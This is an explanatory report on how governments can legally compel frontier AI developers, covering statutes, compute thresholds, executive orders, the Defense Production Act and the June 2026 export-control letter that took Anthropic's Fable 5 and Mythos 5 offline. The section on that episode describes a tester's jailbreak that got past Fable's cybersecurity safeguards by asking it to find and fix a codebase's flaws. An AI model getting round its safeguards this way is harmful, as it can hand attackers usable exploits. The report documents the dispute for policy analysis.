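# Enforcing Government Directives on Frontier AI Developers: Legal Powers, Timing and Deterrence

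## What makes a government directive enforceable

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have told such companies to report large training runs, publish safety plans, secure their models against theft and disclose serious incidents. A directive here means any such instruction, whether a legislature wrote it into law or an official made it as a request backed by pressure. Directives differ greatly in legal force, which is only one of the factors that determine whether a company changes its behavior.

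### Five kinds of directive

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and it lets the state attorney general sue for a penalty when they don't (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, a database of AI laws).

A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under power given to it by a statute. For example, the US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations list more than 3,000 items that need a license for export to some or all countries, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Official guidance is weaker than a regulation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI models states that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice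 can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on those guidelines, so a company that ignores them is relying on winning in court.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only through powers that a statute or the Constitution grants. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information from industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

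Export law lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a license for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The Institute for Law & AI cites the letter that Nvidia received on August 26, 2022, about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, without the months of public comment that a new regulation normally needs. The June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline was also based on export controls.

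A voluntary commitment, such as the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, creates no legal duty by itself, but a statute can later make it binding. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 then made it a violation for a large developer to fail to follow its own framework. These developers still write their own frameworks, but the state can now sue them for not following them.

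### The enforcement chain

These instruments can change a company's conduct only if six conditions are met. The government needs legal authority. The duty has to be clear enough that both sides can tell a breach from compliance. Someone has to detect the breach. The resulting official decision has to survive in court. Officials have to be able to impose a sanction or stop the activity. Finally, all of this has to happen in time to matter.

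A directive can fail because the government lacks the authority to issue it, because its terms are unclear, or because a court strikes it down. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing American powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California and New York attach duties to a developer's "extensive" internal use of a model without defining the word. In the 1990s, judges struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech in advance. Whether the same reasoning would protect the publication of an AI model is unsettled.

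SB 53 also imposes duties on smaller developers without a civil penalty for violating them. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents. But the civil penalty applies only to a *large* frontier developer, defined as one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales could train and deploy one of the most capable models in the world without publishing the report and owe no civil penalty under the statute.

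A directive can fail because one link is missing, even if the others are strong. Suppose a statute forbids any company to use a new model in its own research before it files a risk assessment. The statute is valid and precisely worded, the courts act quickly, and the fine would ruin a violator. A company finishes a model in March and starts using it that night to write code for the next one. No customer uses the model, and the regulator has no inspector on site. The company files its assessment in September, the same week it announces the product, when the successor is already half trained. The statute did not prevent this because the regulator had no way to find out in March.

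If the six links were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 53 percent of the time. If five of them had a 95 percent chance but detection had only a 10 percent chance, the figure would drop to about 8 percent. Real links are not independent (an agency that can demand documents will also detect more), so these numbers are only illustrative. They do suggest that a legislature gains little by raising a fine when another link is the weak one.

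### The stages of a model's life

What a government can usefully order depends on how far along a model is.

A government could require notice before a large training run begins, set security standards for the model's weights (the parameters adjusted during training), demand a license, or order the run to stop. Existing law mostly relies on the milder of these powers. New York comes closest to a precondition. The amending bill for its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so filing it registers the developer but doesn't require the state to approve the model.

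The next stage is usually internal deployment, in which the developer itself uses a model it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the premise that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Kwon and Casper explain that this stage can be riskier than a public launch because internal versions often have fewer safeguards and may have access to company code or permission to start training runs, which no outside customer gets. A government could require a risk assessment before such use, restrict which employees have access, or place inspectors on site, as American nuclear regulators do. California has chosen a lighter measure, under which large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

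Legal duties that begin when a model is deployed or placed on the market may not cover internal use. In ordinary technical usage, deployment includes running a model inside the company, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the word that way. In SB 53, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a duty that begins at deployment doesn't begin with internal use. The European Commission counts a model used only internally by its provider as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. A developer that used a model purely to design its successor could argue that it had neither deployed the model under SB 53 nor placed it on the EU market.

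In a limited release, the developer opens the model to chosen testers or customers. At this stage, a government could order outside testing, customer identity checks, or the exclusion of users in named countries. California's definition of deployment covers selling access to a handful of clients but not giving outside evaluators access to test the model.

Public release usually means anyone can send requests to a model that still runs on servers the developer controls. Officials can demand added safeguards, require incident reports, or order the developer to suspend access. The developer can carry out a suspension because it still holds the only authorized copy of the weights.

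Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model, because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this step as irrevocable and identifies the remaining points of control as the platforms that distribute copies and the businesses that build on them. American export regulations also generally exempt software that its owner has published without restriction. An order meant to keep a model from certain users therefore has to arrive before publication, and probably well before if there is going to be a legal dispute over it.

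### Training compute as a trigger

A law about frontier models has to identify which models it covers, ideally before they exist. Most legislators have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, roughly 53,000 of these chips would take about ten weeks to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

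| Instrument | Training operations | What crossing the line brings |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 | The model probably counts as general-purpose; the provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with notice to the Commission, model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity duties |
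| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 | Reports to the US government on training, security of the weights and safety tests |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework as well if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

Illinois has since adopted the same compute and revenue tests in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York first separated large developers from others by compute and later copied California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

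Heim and Koessler argue for a training compute threshold because a company can estimate compute before training starts, the calculation costs little, and an outsider such as a cloud provider could check it. More compute also tends to mean a more capable model and a richer developer, so the threshold spares small firms. Testing directly for dangerous capabilities would track risk better, but nobody can do that before the model exists. They recommend using compute as a first filter to bring a model to a regulator's attention, then using closer evaluation to decide what safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with separate purposes.

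European law comes close to this design. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that crosses 10^25 operations is only presumed to be highly capable. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. California's threshold is a plain definition, with no procedure for rebuttal or designation.

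Some treaty proposals would use a compute threshold to ban training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, four of which give figures, and finds that bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest threshold would ban some training runs below the EU's line for systemic risk. Compute seems tolerable as a crude proxy for deciding which developers must file paperwork, but much less so for deciding which training runs to ban.

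Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training compute grows. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that pace the leading models go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in roughly twenty months. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex in April that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the reviewing department can only recommend changes.

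Better methods also let developers get more capability from less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that might need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers when used. The existing thresholds ignore computation during use, so the second model would fall below both the European and the American thresholds. Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which training steps count. Heim and Koessler would have left out fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which in 2024 typically added around 1 percent to the total. California and New York count it, along with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. The states' choice looks sounder the more computation developers spend on those later steps.

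The compute threshold also depends, for now, on the developer's own count, even though it is the most objective number used as a test in AI law. An outside check is possible in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical means of verifying the figure a company reports or detecting an unreported run.

### Lawful, obeyed, effective

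People arguing about enforcement often do not distinguish whether an order is lawful, whether the company obeys it, and whether it prevents the harm that prompted it.

An order can stay in effect for a long time without anyone settling whether it is lawful. Critics claimed that Executive Order 14110 stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose. But when the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the issue, no company had sued, and the Commerce Department was already requiring reports. Compliance is poor evidence that an order is valid, because a company may comply with a legally doubtful order if a lawsuit would cost more or if it wants the government as a customer.

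A company can also obey a directive and still cause the harm the directive was meant to prevent. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, with the stated aim of limiting China's access to them. Nvidia complied by altering its A100 and H100 chips to fit within the rule, and sold the modified versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. Commerce closed this gap in October 2023.

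The developer of an open-weight model can comply fully with a directive, and the directive can still have no effect. If a court upheld an order to withdraw the model, the developer might delete every file it holds, but anyone who had already downloaded a copy could keep running it.

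## What an executive order can require of an AI company

A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, and federal agencies then have to carry it out. A private company isn't part of the executive branch, so it can ask a court whether any law gives the president the power to command it.

### The steel seizure case

The Supreme Court set out this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize and run most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and on June 2, fifty-five days after the order, the Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it.

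Two statutes let the government take private property under certain conditions. One was the Defense Production Act, then less than two years old. The government admitted it had not met those conditions, and its lawyers considered the statutory procedure too slow for the crisis.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson thought presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such a crisis.

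No federal statute sets up a licensing system for AI models. A president who wanted to require companies to get a license before training or releasing a model would have to rely on a statute written for another purpose, and a court would ask whether that statute authorizes the requirement.

Presidents have much more freedom to direct the government itself. They can tell agencies what to buy, which crimes to prioritize and which lawsuits to bring, as Trump did in his order against state AI laws. These instructions can greatly affect a company even though they don't require it to do anything.

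### The 2023 order on reporting

Of the three AI orders discussed here, only Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, compelled developers to act. It required the Commerce Secretary to demand reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health.

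A company had to describe its current and planned training, say who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The reporting threshold was usually 10^26 training operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

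The order did not require a model to pass any test. If a company's own testers found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the company had to tell the government, but the order did not stop it from then releasing the model.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the demand into a routine quarterly report. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The Defense Production Act still authorized the government to collect information, but applying it to AI developers had been a president's choice, and the next president could reverse that choice without asking Congress. A reporting duty in a statute would have been harder to remove.

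### The June 2026 order on voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after withdrawing a broader version. He had planned to sign that version on May 21 but disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology industry leaders. Executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

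*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order Trump did sign, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

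The order's 30-day period comes before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. Summaries of the order, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, often describe it instead as a period before public release. If a developer gives trusted partners a model a month before the public gets it, the government could start testing two months before public release.

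A developer that declines to take part violates nothing. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits only what the section authorizes and does not promise that the government will never impose such a requirement. The government keeps any powers it has under other statutes, most obviously export-control law. Still, King & Spalding quote a social media post from the time in which the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and warned that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

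The mandatory parts of the order are addressed to officials. For example, the order told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding directives on defending civilian government systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as July 2. The order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions can send a private person to prison only because Congress had already made the conduct a crime.

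Voluntary review can still change what companies do. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. It also thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A developer that expects this may prefer to join early, while it can still influence the terms.

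### The September 2026 order on terminology

Executive Order 14434, signed on September 29, 2026, requires even less of companies. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty or enforcement provision. On October 8, Trump posted that the White House regards people who keep using the old term as "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty.

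The new term also doesn't change what the law covers. For now it has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless they are amended.

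The order could matter later because it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to send Trump draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the draft had to cover whether the new definition should modify or replace the one in current law, and which other statutes would need amending. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, so Kratsios could have met the deadline without anyone outside the government seeing the text.

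Only Congress can rewrite a statutory definition, so even a finished proposal would not change the law by itself. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, ordinary prediction software might fall outside laws that now cover it, while a broader one might bring in products whose makers don't think of themselves as AI companies.

### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to go beyond these orders would probably look first at the Defense Production Act. The parts of the act most relevant to an AI developer do quite different things, although people often speak of "invoking" it as if it were a single power.

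Title I concerns contracts and supplies. It lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defense (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). If a developer's servers were full, the government could use this power to have its order for computing time or model access filled before other customers' orders.

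It is much less clear that the government could use Title I to make a company build something new. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply. If an agency ordered a model without its safety restrictions, it would argue that this is the same product with different settings, while the developer would argue that it has never sold such a model and would have to train one. That question was relevant when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in 2026.

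Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to allocate scarce medical supplies. In principle, a president might try to allocate AI chips or data-center capacity in the same way, which could deprive a training run of computing power. This would come closer to stopping a model than anything in the three orders.

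It would also face a stricter test. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A fear that a new model is dangerous doesn't obviously meet that test. Congress wrote it to address shortages, and an official who wants less of something produced would be using the title for the opposite purpose.

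Order 14110 used the information power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. This power lets the president obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. The statute mentions reports, records, sworn testimony and the inspection of premises, so it could support much more than the 2023 questionnaire. The Commerce Department ordinarily uses the power to survey industries that supply the military. One apparent example is a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on 3D printing for defense, which Newsroom America listed under the act in November 2026.

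Critics of Order 14110 thought the Defense Production Act's information power exists to help the government use the act's other powers, such as placing priority contracts, and that a standing duty to report safety tests has little to do with buying anything. The order's defenders could answer that the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that the government can't judge whether industry can supply reliable AI without knowing how the models perform in tests. The disagreement is about how closely a demand for information has to be tied to production. The defenders' reading seems plausible for a survey of what models can do and how well companies guard them, but it becomes less plausible as the demands start to resemble permanent supervision of an industry.

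Neither reading would let the government use Title VII to block a release, since the title authorizes officials to collect information. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, but willful refusal is a crime that can also carry up to a year in prison.

### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended them before that date for about ten weeks.

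Congress extended the act in a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, changes the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the measure 90–6 on August 8 and the House cleared it 370–48 on September 1, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

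The administration has since acted as though the act is in force. In October it used the act's Title III, which covers loans, purchases and subsidies, to support a natural gas pipeline and an electricity transmission project, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A presidential determination, summarized in Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), also declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defense. These uses show how broadly a president can read "national defense" when giving out money. Companies that receive subsidies have no reason to challenge that reading in court, and courts may read the phrase more narrowly when a president uses it to compel a company.

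In early December, the act's longer-term future was still undecided. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, through March 31, 2027. The act would need a new extension in that law or another. It could realistically lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025 and for most of a year in 1990 and 1991. During a lapse, the government could not use the expired powers to issue new demands to an AI developer.

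A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) would attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress passed the multiyear renewal for fiscal year 2019 as part of a defense bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

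The House bill would change both powers described above. It would allow priority orders only in response to a national emergency or natural disaster declared by the president, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. This limit is weaker than it looks, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, still a small sum for a frontier developer. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, whose work would include studying how AI affects national defense.

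### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The other obvious candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American economic sanctions. It carries heavier penalties than the Defense Production Act, since a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These powers suit an order that forbids an American developer to serve a hostile government, but they are much less suited to halting a training run in Texas if the company and its customers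 are American and the feared harm is an accident.

Order 14110 also used this act, but only for dealings with foreigners. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department published a proposal in January 2024.

The act also has an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. The president may not use the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The exception covers any format or medium, and the statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on it to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. They reasoned that the videos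 Americans exchanged on the app were informational materials, so banning the app would at least indirectly regulate them.

An AI developer could make a similar argument. A chatbot's answers are text and images, and users abroad receive them much as they receive a news feed. The argument is harder to make for the weights. They are a file of numbers, which can carry information like any other published file, but a buyer wants them as a working machine, and nothing on the statute's list works like one. A judge might well protect the outputs but not the weights.

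Even a developer that won this argument might not be protected, because the exception leaves out some exports that the government already controls on national-security grounds. The exception therefore offers less protection for a model that export-control law clearly covers.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding by six votes to three that it does not authorize tariffs. The president had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" to impose import duties on most of the world. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that Congress normally delegates the power to tax explicitly, and that the act never mentions tariffs or duties.

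The majority split over the reasoning. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast economic importance needs clear authorization from Congress. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

The tariff ruling left the power to block foreign transactions intact, so it would not protect a developer from an order to cut off a sanctioned customer. It would matter if a president claimed that the word "regulate" in the act authorized a general licensing system for AI models. Licensing an entire domestic industry would be a broader claim of power than the 2023 reporting rule, and a developer's lawyers would lead with the tariff case in challenging it. They could also cite *Youngstown*, which a court could apply if it found that the statute gave the president no such power.

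### Requests without an order

The government can avoid all these questions by asking a company to act instead of ordering it to. In 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request, despite objecting to it.

Officials need no statute to make a request, and a request gives the company very little to challenge in court. *Youngstown* reached the Supreme Court in under two months because Truman had signed an order and Sawyer had seized the mills, which gave the owners specific government actions to challenge. A developer that agrees to hold back a model has, on paper, made its own business decision. If it later sued, the government would argue that the developer could have refused.

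The law puts some limits on how officials can pressure companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York financial regulator had urged insurers to stop doing business with the gun-rights group and had allegedly hinted that she would go easier on those that did. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies, but may not threaten government action to make them suppress speech on the officials' behalf. Judges look at the official's tone, whether she has power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

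A frontier developer could satisfy some of these tests fairly easily. The federal government is a large customer and controls export licenses, so a polite call from an official with that power may not need to include a threat to be coercive. But *Vullo* protects speech, and courts have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech. A government that asked for a delay because it feared cyberattacks would also have a better explanation than a regulator who disliked a group's politics.

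Customers who lose access would have an even harder time in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users whose posts had been removed claimed that federal officials had pressed the companies to remove them. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the officials while the case continued. They had not shown that the government, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause the future harm they feared. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 on the first day would face the same problem, since OpenAI also has its own reasons to release models in stages. In practice, the developer is usually the only party able to contest a request, and it has to decide whether a few weeks of wider sales justify a fight with a government whose cooperation it will need for its next model.

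## The export-control order that took two models offline in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that made federal review of new AI models voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. The department relied on its power under export law to decide which foreigners, abroad or inside the United States, may receive sensitive American technology. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

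### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop it from doing risky cybersecurity work. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos and gave it to a much smaller group.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did, as Business Standard reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its older models available.

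Anthropic's staff then held video meetings with officials, and its engineers went to the Commerce Department on Monday. On June 23 a customer sued the government. On June 26 Anthropic announced that the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations. According to CNA, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after the letter, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

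Mythos came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards and the dispute was about a way around Fable's. One likely reason is that officials could approve Mythos's recipients one at a time, while Fable was open to anyone who signed up. OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

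When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither a statute nor the June 2 order required federal approval, but in practice Anthropic needed it during the eighteen days the controls lasted.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The letter covered transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", but it did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States. Export law defines a foreign person by citizenship and immigration status, so blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off users abroad but not, for example, a French engineer living in Ohio on a work visa.

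To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person behind each request. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had no reliable way to check this in real time. An email address and a credit card number don't establish nationality.

Business customers were harder still. Many of them reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. A request might come from any employee, a customer of that business, or an automated agent. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could make an illegal export without anyone logging in to Claude, because a sales platform or coding tool might pass a foreign colleague's work to the model automatically.

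With more notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some American customers. Companies that handle controlled weapons designs already run separate systems for US persons, and a developer could ask business customers to certify who would use a model. These measures take weeks to set up, but the letter took effect at once, so a restriction on foreigners led to a shutdown for all users.

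The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who previously advised the Justice Department on national security.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and his department declined to comment on it. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case.

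According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable (a way to get past its safeguards). Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that the government reluctantly used export controls because Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

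Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* collects other press reports from that week. According to one, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. In another, an unnamed source said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model.

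In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said it had confirmed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

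The company also defended its safeguards. Before the launch, it had spent weeks testing them with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, so it also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days. It argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

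Both sides agree that a tester got past some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about what the tester gained. Anthropic's description of the prompt doesn't settle this, because a list of flaws helps an attacker as much as it helps a programmer who wants to fix them. A better test would be to give the same code to GPT-5.5 and compare the results. Anthropic said it had checked what other models could do. The National Security Agency reportedly confirmed that the jailbreak worked, but that doesn't show what the tester gained.

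Anthropic's statement did not address Sacks's claim that the company had refused an earlier request to fix or withdraw the model. If he was right, the letter was less of a surprise than Anthropic made it seem.

Some circumstances suggested that a grudge lay behind the order. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the order to the Pentagon's own dispute with Anthropic. Officials could reply that they had seen a working jailbreak only for Fable. The quick reversal is consistent with either explanation, since Anthropic may have fixed a serious weakness in two weeks or officials may have decided the weakness was never very serious.

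### How a license-requirement letter works

Most export controls apply to everyone who exports a listed item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also restrict a single company by sending it a license-requirement letter, or "is informed" letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. The company then cannot legally export the item named in the letter without a license.

The bureau doesn't have to publish such a letter or send one to the company's competitors. Outsiders could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

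The department can skip public comment because its regulations allow it to notify companies individually. The statute behind those regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires public comment on new rules and lets people sue over arbitrary ones. The exemption lets the department issue a letter quickly and leaves the recipient fewer grounds to sue.

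Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, dates from 2021. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of ending up with the military-intelligence services of countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule lists Russia's GRU among those services. License applications under the rule face a presumption of denial.

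The rule fits poorly with an order that covered Canadians and Danes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published after the shutdown, calls the citation odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The government could answer that a Chinese agency can open an account through a front company in any country, so only a worldwide restriction would keep it out. The reported suspicion about a China-linked group would support that argument better than the jailbreak. Even so, reading "specific exports" to mean every transfer to every foreigner is a strain.

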